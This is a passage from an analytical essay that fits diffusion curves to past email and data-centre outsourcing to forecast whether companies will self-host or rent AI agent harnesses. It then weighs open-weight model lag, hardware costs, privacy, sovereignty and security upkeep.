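Company software also doesn't have to get past other firms' spam filters, so the owner of a warehouse database can put off the decision until the hardware wears out, or longer. Buildings last longer still, and 27% of respondents to Uptime's 2026 survey work in data centres more than 15 years old. In each year from 2021 to 2025, 58% to 67% of Uptime's respondents said the capacity of their own data centres was growing.

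Finally, managers increasingly worry about handing over their data. Donnellan and colleagues found that the share of respondents who see data security as an obstacle to using the cloud rose from 60% in 2024 to 68% in 2026, while the share citing regulation rose from 44% to 55%. Most organisations moved their email even though it contains secrets too, so security alone can't explain the difference. It probably matters more when a move is also expensive and nothing forces the company to make it.

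An agent that answers routine customer questions is fairly close to email in these respects, because many companies could use the same one. An agent that repairs the shop's payment code has to work with the shop's existing systems, so company computing is a better precedent for agents of that kind. Third parties still had less than half of company workloads twelve years after the flat stretch in Uptime's figures began.

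## Fitting diffusion curves to the historical record

As popular domains gave up their own mail servers and companies gave up their own data centres, the remaining share shrank by roughly 7 to 9% a year in each case. A forecast also needs a rule for how that rate changes as fewer organisations are left to move. A diffusion model provides one, in the form of an equation for how the share of adopters grows over time. Most diffusion models produce an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

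### First-time adoption: the Bass model

Frank Bass published the best-known diffusion model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) (the odd word order is a misprint in the original). Suppose that a fixed group of people will eventually buy a new product, and let *F* be the fraction of them who have bought it so far. Each person who hasn't yet bought has some chance of doing so in the next short period. Bass assumed that this chance has a constant part, *p*, for people who act on their own initiative or respond to advertising, and a part that grows with the number of previous buyers, *qF*, for people who imitate others. Those still to buy make up 1 − *F* of the group, so

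d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

With time in years, *p* averages about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38 across the products researchers have studied. With those values, sales start at 3% of the group a year, when there is nobody to imitate. Once 20% have bought, sales run at about 8.5% of the group a year. They peak a little over six years after launch, when 46% have bought, and then decline because fewer people are left to buy. After twelve years, about 90% have bought.

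Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables. It predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, and Bass then made a long-range forecast for colour television.

### Replacement: the Fisher–Pry model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, dealt with one technology replacing another. Here *F* is the new technology's share of the market and 1 − *F* is the old one's. The model assumes that the new share grows in proportion both to its own size and to what is left to replace:

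d*F*/d*t* = *bF*(1 − *F*)

This is the Bass model with *p* set to zero. Dividing both sides by *F*(1 − *F*) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln(*F*/(1 − *F*)), so

d/d*t* ln(*F*/(1 − *F*)) = *b*

The fraction *F*/(1 − *F*) is the odds of the new technology. If 80% of domains use managed mail, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm (the log-odds) is 1.39. The log-odds rise by the same amount, *b*, every year, so a forecaster can plot them and extend the straight line.

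Even when *b* is constant, the new technology's yearly gain in percentage points varies with its market share. If *b* is 0.10, it gains 2.5 points a year when the market is evenly split, but only 0.9 points a year when it has 90%. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/*b* years, or about 44 years in this case.

The Fisher–Pry model suits a shift between arrangements better than the Bass model, which describes people getting something for the first time. An organisation that moves its mail to Google already had mail. The Bass model also needs a launch date, and its basic form assumes that nobody goes back, but organisations sometimes do take their mail back. The Fisher–Pry model allows for this because it tracks only net share, which is also what mail records and company surveys provide. The Bass model is still a sensible choice for forecasting how many organisations will have any AI agents at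 all.

Fisher and Pry showed that their equation fits a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well, but why it fits is less clear. Spinrad, in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, accepted that markets replace one technology with another but considered the theoretical basis for this curve not well established. For email, *b* summarizes how fast the change went. It combines the effects of imitation, spam filters, prices and ageing servers, and may not stay the same if one of those causes weakens.

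Many markets also have more than two competitors. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models descended from Bass's, covers extensions to successive generations of a product. In Norton and Bass's 1987 version, each generation has its own Bass curve and draws both new customers and customers of the previous generation. The values of *p* and *q* generally stay the same across generations, so data on an old generation can help to forecast its successor. Energy researchers similarly extended the Fisher–Pry model to cover simultaneous competition among wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. Such a model could separate self-run mail, web hosts and the two largest providers, but every extra competitor adds parameters to estimate. With only a first and a last reading for each series, the data can support about a two-way split at most.

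### Three series on the same scale

In 2016, 44.6% of popular domains with mail records ran their own mail server, according to Berezin, and the other 55.4% had someone else handle their mail. The odds of managed mail were therefore 55.4/44.6, or 1.24, and the log-odds were 0.22. By July 2026 the self-run share was 22.4%, so the odds were 77.6/22.4, or 3.46, and the log-odds were 1.24. The log-odds rose by 1.03 in ten years, or about 0.10 a year.

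The same calculation works for the stricter count by Liu and colleagues and for the Uptime Institute's figures on corporate data centres, which exclude small edge sites.

| Series | Self-run at the start | Self-run at the end | Log-odds of managed | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, popular domains, 2016–2026 | 44.6% | 22.4% | 0.22 to 1.24 | 0.10 |
| Mail, fixed set of domains, 2017–2021 | 11.7% | 7.9% | 2.02 to 2.46 | 0.11 |
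| Company workloads, 2020–2026 | 58% | 38% | −0.32 to 0.49 | 0.14 |

The two mail series agree closely, even though one starts at almost four times the level of the other. The old arrangement lost about 7% of its remaining share a year in the first series and 9% in the second. The Fisher–Pry equation accounts for this difference because the fraction lost each year is *bF*, which rises with the managed share, *F*. With *b* at 0.10, the loss should be about 7% when the managed share averages two-thirds and 9% when it averages nine-tenths, as it did in the two series.

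### How much of the agreement is coincidence

Both mail studies follow popular domains over overlapping years, so they are closer to two measurements of one change than to two independent cases. Some of the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Which series match also depends on the scale. Company data centres and Berezin's mail series both lose about 7% of their remaining share a year, while the fixed-set mail series loses it at a different rate. In log-odds, the two mail series match and data centres differ. A forecaster who tries both scales therefore has a good chance of finding two series that agree.

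Small errors in the data also move the slopes a long way:

- If gaps in Berezin's provider list mean that the true self-run share in 2016 was 35%, the slope falls from 0.10 to 0.06.
- An error of one percentage point in the 2021 figure for the fixed set would put its slope anywhere from 0.08 to 0.15.
- An error of four points in the 2026 data centre figure would give 0.11 to 0.16.

Another legitimate explanation for the agreement between the mail slopes could be that matching server names inflates the odds of self-running by the same factor every year, which would have to be about 5.5 here. A constant factor shifts the log odds by a constant amount, so it would distort the level but not the slope. Nobody has shown that the factor stayed constant, and the growth of Berezin's provider list is a reason to doubt that it did.

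Extending the mail line backwards puts managed mail at 10% of popular domains in about 1993, five years before Google existed. Internet providers may have run that much mail at the time, but it seems more likely that the early move was faster than the later one. If so, a slope estimated from the second half of a change is a poor guide to the first half. A range of 0.05 to 0.15 a year represents these three series more fairly than the single figure of 0.10.

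### Where the curve levels off

The original Fisher–Pry model assumes that a substitution which has reached a few per cent will run to completion. For email, that would mean self-run servers eventually disappear. But some organisations may always run their own, and their share is the floor for self-running. If that floor is 15%, managed services can reach at most 85%.

To include a floor, a forecaster applies the model only to the organisations that will eventually move. If *S* is the self-run share and *c* is the floor, the fraction of these organisations that have yet to move is (*S* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The log-odds of this fraction follow the straight line.

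With no floor, the log-odds of managed mail rise by 1.03 between 2026 and 2036, to 2.27, and self-run mail falls to about 9%. With a 15% floor, 35% of the eventual movers had yet to move in 2016 and 9% in 2026. Extending that trend in a straight line in log-odds leaves fewer than 2% of them still to move in 2036, and self-run mail at about 16%. The table adds two other floors. Every curve exactly matches the observed self-run shares of 44.6% in 2016 and 22.4% in 2026.

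| Assumed floor | Slope per year | Self-run in 2021 | Self-run in 2030 | Self-run in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 32.5% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 31.6% | 17.6% | 13.5% |
| 15% | 0.17 | 30.7% | 18.9% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 28.4% | 20.8% | 20.2% |

Two data points cannot distinguish between these rows, and a third would not help much. In 2021, the curves with no floor and with a 15% floor are less than two percentage points apart. Berezin publishes the full series, including readings from the middle of the decade, but the 2022 switch of domain lists alone could have moved the share by two percentage points.

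The latest readings don't show whether the curve with no floor or the one with a 15% floor is right, either. Berezin reports that self-running fell by half a percentage point in the thirty days before 18 July 2026, a pace of about six points a year. At that stage, the curve with no floor implies a fall of 1.8 points a year, and the curve with a 15% floor implies 1.2. The month's fall is too fast for both, so it probably reflects new entries in the provider list or turnover among the domains.

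The plausible floor also depends on who counts as self-hosted. A 15% floor is impossible under the stricter definition, since only 7.9% of the fixed set ran their own mail in 2021. A 5% floor is possible, but it would double that series' slope from 0.11 to 0.22. The two series' slopes, 0.10 and 0.11, therefore match closely only if both floors are zero or happen to affect the slopes about equally.

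How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and how close the series already is to its floor. For mail, the four rows differ by less than five points in 2030 and by almost eleven in 2036. For company data centres, the straight line with no floor gives 26% in 2030, while a floor of 30% gives 33%. Operators expect the share in company-owned data centres to stay at its current level until 2028, which would put the floor near that level.

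### The forecasting record

Researchers have fitted such curves for decades, so there is good evidence on how accurate the forecasts are. Much of that evidence concerns the ceiling, which forecasters usually have to estimate from the same early data as the growth rate.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied how a fitted Bass model changes as new observations are added. They noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, which would mean the market was nearly saturated whenever the model was fitted. Across twelve innovations, with each 10% increase in observed adoption, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, *q* fell by about 10% and *p* rose by about 15%.

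The estimates drifted by about as much in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, which suggests that a poor choice of model is not to blame. In conditions like those of real marketing data, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and *q* 30% too high. Van den Bulte and Lilien argue that the data vary too little to estimate so many parameters reliably. When they added parameters to the model for six of the innovations, the drift got worse.

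Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found a larger error at earlier stages. For each stage, Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 substitutions with a known ceiling and fitted a curve to 50 observations from each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the true ceiling. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. If the managed share were heading for 85%, an early fit would therefore typically put its ceiling at around 34%.

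A second fitting method, which forecasters use more often, had a median estimate of 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times. A forecast of a share should cap the ceiling at 100%, which removes the very high estimates but leaves the low ones.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because when *F* is small, 1 − *F* is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. A low ceiling with slightly faster growth and a high ceiling with slightly slower growth then give almost the same early points, so random noise determines which fits best. The ceiling noticeably affects the data only when growth starts to slow. The growth rate is much easier to estimate early, and its estimates showed little bias in these simulations.

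Outside a simulation, this uncertainty can last for decades, as it has for solar power. Wagenvoort used data from 1975 to 2024 to estimate how much of its eventual growth solar has completed, and the 90% range was 0.3% to 14%.

Forecasters can't simply raise every estimated ceiling by a standard amount. Bemmaor and Lee's *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) reports that estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the true curve is skewed towards early or late adoption, and a forecaster doesn't know the skew in advance.

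#### What happened with 120 technologies

The best recent evidence for curve-fitting comes from *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026). They compiled growth records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, then repeatedly made forecasts using only the data up to an earlier date and compared them with what happened. Even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level, their central forecasts for decades ahead were typically within a factor of two of the actual value.

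They used an asymmetric curve in which growth is fastest at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%, and the last stretch takes longer than the first. On a log-odds graph, its slope gradually falls by a third. This curve beat the symmetric one at every horizon from the 5% starting point, and the Bass model did poorly. For self-run mail, though, the choice of curve hardly matters, and it adds much less uncertainty than the floor does. Fitted to the same two points with no floor, the asymmetric curve gives 9.7% in 2036 and the symmetric one gives 9.4%.

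A forecast accurate to within a factor of two is also less useful for a market share than for solar panels, because a share forecast at 40% could turn out to be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

The main reservation about the result is selection bias. Wagenvoort and colleagues started with 1,362 data series, many of them duplicates or too short, and kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling so that they could check forecasts against the final outcome. They acknowledge a bias towards successful technologies. The result therefore shows how well curves forecast technologies that went on to complete an S-curve, but not how often something at 5% of its ceiling never gets much further, which a forecaster would most like to know about a young arrangement.

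The three series in this section all have survivorship bias. Email and company computing are familiar precedents because many companies moved them to providers, and forecasters seldom collect data on services that companies tried and dropped.

Nuclear power is an exception, which Wagenvoort tested separately because the forecast was likely to go badly. A forecast from data up to 1974 gave a median of about 11,000 terawatt-hours for 2024, over four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The actual figure was still within the 95% range, but only in its lower tail. A forecast from 1984 did reasonably well because growth had already slowed after the Three Mile Island accident. A curve fitted to the 1974 data could not have accounted for the accidents and regulation that followed.

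### What improves a forecast

If a series is too short to estimate its slope or ceiling, a forecaster can get them from other sources. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers, describes setting the parameters by judgement, either from similar products or from surveys of customers' intentions. Wagenvoort and colleagues use a formal version of the first method. They start with the growth rates observed across all 120 technologies and adjust them using each technology's own data.

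Applying the slope of one series in this section to another works about as well as their similarity would suggest. Starting from Berezin's 44.6% in 2016, the slope of the fixed set gives 21.3% self-run mail in 2026, close to the actual 22.4%. The data centre slope gives 17.2%, about five points too low. The first result makes the method look better than it is, since the two series measure much the same change. The second is a fairer test, because a forecast for agents also has to borrow its slope from a different market.

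Analogies can be used alongside other evidence. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, a review of forecasts made before a product has any sales, concludes that no single method is likely to be accurate but that formal models should be at the core. Wagenvoort cites a comparison that gives some support for this emphasis on models, in which simple trend extrapolation beat expert cost forecasts for 48 of 62 technologies. Although costs differ from market shares, experts who misjudge trends in one may well misjudge trends in the other.

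A range of parameters conveys uncertainty more honestly than a single best fit. For self-run mail, slopes of 0.05 to 0.15 a year with no floor give a share of 14% to 19% in 2030, and including the floors from the earlier table raises the top of the range to 21%. The same slopes and floors give 6% to 20% in 2036. The width of these ranges depends on which slopes and floors the forecaster judges plausible, but readers can see that judgement and disagree with it.

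There are also ways to correct the bias itself. Wagenvoort's method simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far their estimated ceilings fall below the true ones, and uses that gap to adjust the real estimate. In simulations where the curves had reached 5% of their ceiling, the median corrected estimate was about right, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. The method requires the noise to take a particular form, and it works less well when the data are few or erratic, and data from a few annual surveys of agents would be both.

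The most useful check on a fitted curve is to hold back the latest years, forecast them from the earlier ones and measure the error. A good fit is not enough, because many different S-curves fit the same history and then diverge. Meade and Islam (1998) counted 29 candidate models in the literature and judged them by stability as well as fit.

Company data centres provide a rough test of this kind. They held about 65% of workloads in 2014 and 58% in 2020, a decline of 0.05 a year in log-odds. A line through those two points forecasts 51% for 2026, but the survey found 38%. If the 65% included edge sites, the true decline before 2020 was slower and the forecast missed by even more. The forecast was wrong because the decline sped up, and neither adding a floor nor fitting a different curve would have fixed that.

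Holding back data shows how wide the stated range should be, though it cannot prevent such an error. Wagenvoort and colleagues found in their own tests that actual outcomes fell outside the forecast ranges somewhat too often, so they widened the ranges for solar and wind power. The forecast for the precedent closest to complicated company software missed by 13 points in six years, which is a reason to widen the ranges here too.

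## How agents differ from the historical cases

A forecast for agents based on the historical curve for email or company computing could be misleading, because that curve reflects the effects of spam filters or ageing servers and leaves out anything new about agents.

The forecast depends on who operates the harness, and a company can run its own harness while renting the best model on the market. Most arguments about "local AI" concern who runs the model, so some of the strongest forces in that debate hardly affect the forecast.

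### How far open-weight models trail

A company that runs its own model may get worse work than it could get from a rented one. Companies that ran their own email or storage did not face this disadvantage. A company's own mail server, for example, delivers much the same mail as Google's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models lagged by similar amounts on the day their weights came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

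On an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, open-weight models have had an average lag of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

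Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even without meaning to.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a command line, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' agent sessions turn out, although it was the highest-placed open-weight model.

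The gap also changes quickly. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in October Kimi was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. A forecaster who looked in only one of those months would be misled.

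Few companies could run Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro themselves. Its download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even in compressed form. That is more than the combined memory of ten high-end desktop machines with 128 gigabytes each.

Models that fit on a personal computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model for a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, and warned that the real lag might be longer. In July 2026, the Belgian research institute imec tested several set-ups on 64 coding tasks. A model on one graphics card solved roughly a third of them, while the frontier model solved 40 (*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, 2026). The largest open-weight model in the original test matched the frontier model, but it needed a server with eight data-centre processors.

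### Whether the gap matters once a model is good enough

If companies gave agents the same jobs every year, a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models would delay self-hosting by only a few months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. By December, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1 on four tests, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. A company whose work needed nothing better than GPT-4o could have switched to hosting DeepSeek V3 itself then.

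*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. It also observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so customers keep paying for them. By 2030, the same company could use an open-weight model to sort invoices and a closed one to redesign its payment system.

It is also harder for a model to be good enough for an agent than for a chatbot. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that local models could correctly answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions, but an agent's mistakes accumulate over many steps. If a job takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of jobs, while one at 98% finishes about 36%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so they usually fail less often than this,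 but a slightly less accurate model can still finish far fewer jobs.

Better open-weight models would lower the managed share if they led more companies to run their own models, because a company that runs its own model will usually run its own harness too. A company that keeps renting the model can run the harness itself or use a managed platform.

### Measurements from power electronics

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) tested agents on ordinary engineering work. The agents repaired faulty simulations of power converters, tuned controllers and built new models from written specifications. The main local model, the open-weight Flash-Next, ran on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The main cloud model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A separate script checked each result without relying on the agent's own report of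 success.

The local agent passed 73% of repair tasks and 75% of tasks that carried out one step of an existing design. It passed only 7% of tasks that added a function to a working model and 8% of tasks that required tuning a controller in a single attempt.

The local agent's success at building a model from a specification depended heavily on its token budget, the limit on how much text it could generate. With 115,000 tokens, it passed 1 of 48 runs, and in 26 of them it submitted the empty template because it used up its budget before filling anything in. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The cloud model passed 12 of 12 with the smaller budget and never used more than half of it. Each success took 5.2 hours locally and 23 minutes in the cloud.

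The gap was smaller on thirteen studies of power networks, in which the agent had to find a setting or a number by simulating a model it was given. The cloud model passed all thirteen, while the local one passed nine on its first attempt and twelve on its second.

Li and colleagues calculate the energy per solved task as

*E*(solved) = *E*(pass) + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *E*(fail)

where *p* is the success rate and the other terms are the average energy of a passing and a failing run. The same equation works for time and tokens. At a success rate of one half, each success comes with one failure. At 1 in 48, it comes with 47. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b used the least energy per run, a median of 8.6 kilojoules, but it passed only 8 of 111 repair runs, so each solved task took 215 kilojoules. A cheap model that usually fails is therefore expensive.

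Improving what the agent could see often helped more than extra computation. On one tuning task, the local model passed 3 of 160 runs with a single attempt at each. When it could see the simulated result of each proposal and try again, it passed 15 of 16. A company needs someone on staff to build this kind of feedback. Li and colleagues found that their largest cost was labour, mostly writing and calibrating the checks.

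The study changes the model and the hardware together, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from each. It also doesn't test a managed harness, because both the local and the cloud agents used OpenAI's Codex CLI, running on the laboratory's own machine. Even the "cloud" agents were therefore self-hosted under the operator test. The results are a good argument for renting a model, but they aren't evidence for or against renting a harness.

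### A break-even example

In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol read 440,000 tokens and generated 6,200 on one of the building tasks. Willison gives its price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million generated, so the job would cost $0.94 without discounts. But about 92% of what the model read was text it had already processed earlier in the job, and providers usually charge much less for that. With a 90% discount on the repeated text, the job would cost about $0.22.

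A machine with the DGX Spark's chip cost $7,901 on 28 November 2026, or $219 a month over three years, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). The table excludes electricity, which adds only a few cents per solved task. In the table, a cloud repair costs as much as the building task did, although the real cost is probably lower.

| | Building from a specification | Repair |
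|---|---|---|
| Local time per solved task | 5.2 hours | About 47 minutes |
| Most the machine can solve in a month | 140 | 930 |
| Needed to break even, no discount | 233 | 233 |
| Needed to break even, 90% discount | 1,020 | 1,020 |

The machine can't pay for itself by building models, even if it is busy all the time. It can pay for itself by doing repairs if the provider gives no discount and the machine is busy at least a quarter of the time, or about 42 hours a week. With the discount, the machine wouldn't have time to complete enough repairs.

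The 2026 memory shortage made this worse. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) explains that desktop AI machines use the same memory that data centres are buying up. The computer maker Framework sold a machine with 128 gigabytes for $1,999 at launch in February 2025 and $2,459 in January 2026. By late November, the lowest price Voltgrid News found for that much memory was $3,499.99. Prices for rented models held steady or fell over the same period. If the $7,901 machine cost half as much, the four break-even figures would also halve. Repairs would then pay even with the discount, and building models would pay without it. A forecast to 2030 should allow for such a drop in price, since memory shortages have ended before.

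For larger machines, too, the savings depend on how heavily the hardware is used. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that a company would need $240,000 of hardware to run Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. Running eight hours a day on 22 working days a month, that hardware could process 507 million tokens. If every token replaced one that would have cost $10 per million, the hardware would pay for itself in 47 months, or in 11 months if it ran day and night. These figures exclude electricity and staff. imec advises that buying processors will probably not save money, although keeping data on site may justify it.

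One exception is OpenFaaS, a small software firm. Ellis, who runs it, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that the firm's graphics card paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis still doesn't trust the local model to run unsupervised, because it can get stuck in endless loops and make things up.

Heavy users may also pay far less than list price for a rented model. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that a $200 subscription could cover as much as $14,000 of use at list prices. If providers end these discounts, some customers will switch to open-weight models, and Morales describes firms already doing so to stretch their budgets. But renting is also the easiest way to use open-weight models, so most customers who switch would still use a managed model.

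Harness costs, by contrast, favour managed harnesses for small users but give the largest users a reason to run their own. At Anthropic's fee of $0.08 per running hour, three agents running continuously cost about $2,100 a year, much less than the engineering time needed to maintain a harness would cost. A thousand such agents cost about $701,000 a year, enough to employ several engineers.

### Files, licences and devices on site

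An email provider needs little access to a customer's other machines, but an agent may need source code, passwords, an internal database and sometimes a physical device. In engineering, software licences can also restrict where the work is done. Li and colleagues note that some companies are allowed to use their simulators only on site.

These access needs constrain where the sandbox and tools run more than where the harness runs. Self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels already let a managed harness work with systems inside a company's network. The needs therefore favour split deployments, where the的 harness is managed but the sandbox and tools stay inside the company's network, and these count as managed.

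Network delay hardly changes this. The local agent in one building task made 152 tool calls in 80 minutes. If reaching a distant harness had added a tenth of a second to each call, the job would have taken about 15 seconds longer. Distance matters more for an agent that controls a machine in real time or works on a site with an unreliable connection.

The exception is agents that run on employees' own computers. A coding agent on a laptop can use the files, browser and logins already there, so the laptop is the simplest place to run its harness. Such agents could keep the self-hosted share of tasks high even if companies rent almost everything they set up formally.

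### Privacy, data-protection rules and sovereignty

Ellis (2026), in *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks*, gives the privacy argument for local models. With a hosted model, the provider receives every token of a request and may keep the text for up to 30 days, even if the customer opts out of training. OpenFaaS bought four machines partly for this reason, though Ellis found the cost of the second pair painful and hard to justify.

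A company that runs its own harness but not its own model gets much less privacy than one that runs both, because the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads. A company that can't let its designs leave its own systems therefore has to run the model too. A company that accepts a provider's promises about data retention has already accepted most of the risk of a managed harness.

Data-protection law alone rarely determines whether a company uses a managed platform or hosts its own agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company pass personal data to a provider under a suitable contract, though it restricts transfers outside the EU. For ordinary customer data, the law is therefore more likely to determine the contract and the region than to require the company to run its own machines. The rules for export-controlled designs and some government work are stricter,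 and organisations subject to them will probably self-host even if most others use managed platforms.

Countries and companies increasingly want to keep their data under their own legal control, a concern known as sovereignty. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,000 senior executives in which 68% found it challenging to meet sovereignty requirements across different regions. But a European company can meet many of these requirements by using a European provider. When sanctions pushed Russian websites away from foreign hosts, the share of Russian providers grew. Sovereignty may therefore spread managed agents across more providers without much reducing the number of managed agents.

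### Security upkeep and dependence on a provider

A company that runs its own harness also has to keep it secure, and AI is shortening the time it has to do so. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them in an update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A harness is an attractive target because it holds credentials and reads untrusted text. A provider can patch every customer's harness at once, while a small firm may take weeks to patch its own. But a successful attack on a provider could expose thousands of customers.

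Fear of depending on a provider pushes users away from managed platforms and towards their own hardware. A provider can raise its prices, limit use or withdraw a model. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would make limits more likely. imec lists having a system "nobody can rate-limit" among the better reasons to own hardware.

For most companies, a cheaper protection is to own the harness and keep the choice of model open. Li and colleagues ran several open-weight models and a closed OpenAI model through the same Codex CLI, so even a harness designed around one company's models can work with others. The protection is incomplete, because a company would lose some of the performance that comes from a close fit between model and harness. Still, the need for protection is one of the few arguments that apply directly to the harness, and it grows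 stronger as agents take on work that a company can't allow to be interrupted.

### Agents that help with the move

Agents can do part of a migration themselves. To move a harness, a company has to rewrite the connections to its tools, convert old session records, and test that the agent still behaves properly.

The evidence that agents can do this is encouraging but indirect. In a later run of imec's coding tasks, the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 86.4%, although some of the tasks may have been in its training data. The repairs in the power-electronics study resemble much of a server administrator's work, since the agent has to find a fault in an existing system and fix it without disturbing the rest. But both tests took place in controlled settings, and a failed migration can lose real data. Migrations would also still take a lot of checking, even if an agent wrote the code. 37signals had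 to check repeatedly for missing data when it moved its files.

Easier migration weakens lock-in both to managed platforms and to companies' own harnesses. A company could leave a provider after a price rise, or give up its own harness after a month of crashes. This makes a steeper slope in the Fisher–Pry model plausible, but the slope could be positive or negative. It also makes reversals more likely, so a forecast should allow the managed share to rise and then fall.

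Easier administration mainly favors self-hosting. If agents can reliably restart one another after a crash and renew their own logins, providers lose part of their best advantage. The firm Every gave up its OpenClaw machines because of these chores, which shows that agents could not yet handle them dependably enough for everyone in 2026.

### What surveys of AI workloads can show

Several surveys suggest that companies are bringing AI back in-house. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) finds that 96% of organisations run AI across the cloud, their own premises and smaller "edge" sites, and that 60% have moved some AI workloads back from the cloud. Cisco's *Where should AI live?* reports that a company's cloud spending rises by an average of 30% after it deploys AI. The research firm Omdia surveyed 1,201 IT leaders for Cisco, which sells networking equipment and servers for companies'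 own data centres.

Broadcom, which sells private cloud software, reports in *Private Cloud Outlook 2026* (2026) that 56% of organisations run or plan to run AI models in production in a private cloud, against 41% in a public one. Shenoy (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes a survey of 1,800 senior IT leaders in eight countries. Cloudian, which sells storage for companies' own premises, reports the highest figure in its *Enterprise AI Infrastructure Survey 2026* (2026), in which nearly 79% of 203 respondents had moved some AI workloads out of the public cloud.

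All three companies profit if customers believe these results, which is a reason to discount them but not ignore them. The direction they report is believable, since Uptime Institute found that 40% of companies had moved some application off the public cloud within a year. The wording is a bigger problem than the bias because, as in Uptime's survey, a company counts after a single move, and "AI workloads" can mean training, search or a chatbot. None of these results shows who operates an agent's harness.

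Cisco's respondents expect a slight shift towards the public cloud, even though most have already moved something out of it. This may be the most informative finding, because it goes against the sponsor's interest. Together with the 96% who use a mixture, it suggests that companies adjust where each workload runs and don't expect to move everything to one side.

The table rates, by judgement, each force's likely effect on who operates the harness. On balance, the ratings favour faster change than with email and a wider gap between small and heavy users. They give less support to a forecast for or against managed platforms.

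| Force | Direction | Strength | Part most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models trail the best managed ones | Slightly towards managed | Weak | Model |
| Open-weight models become good enough for routine jobs | Towards self-hosted | Moderate | Model, then harness |
| Local hardware is expensive and often idle | Slightly towards managed | Weak | Model |
| Harness fees compared with engineers' time | Managed for small users, self-hosted for the largest | Moderate | Harness |
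| Files, licences and devices on site | Towards split deployments | Moderate | Sandbox and tools |
| Agents on employees' own computers | Towards self-hosted, mainly by share of tasks | Strong | Harness |
| Network delay | Towards self-hosted | Very weak | Sandbox and tools |
| Privacy and data-protection rules | Towards self-hosted | Weak in general, strong for secret or export-controlled work | Model and session record |
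| Sovereignty | Towards domestic providers, sometimes self-hosted | Moderate | Model, harness and session record |
| Security upkeep | Towards managed | Moderate | Harness and credentials |
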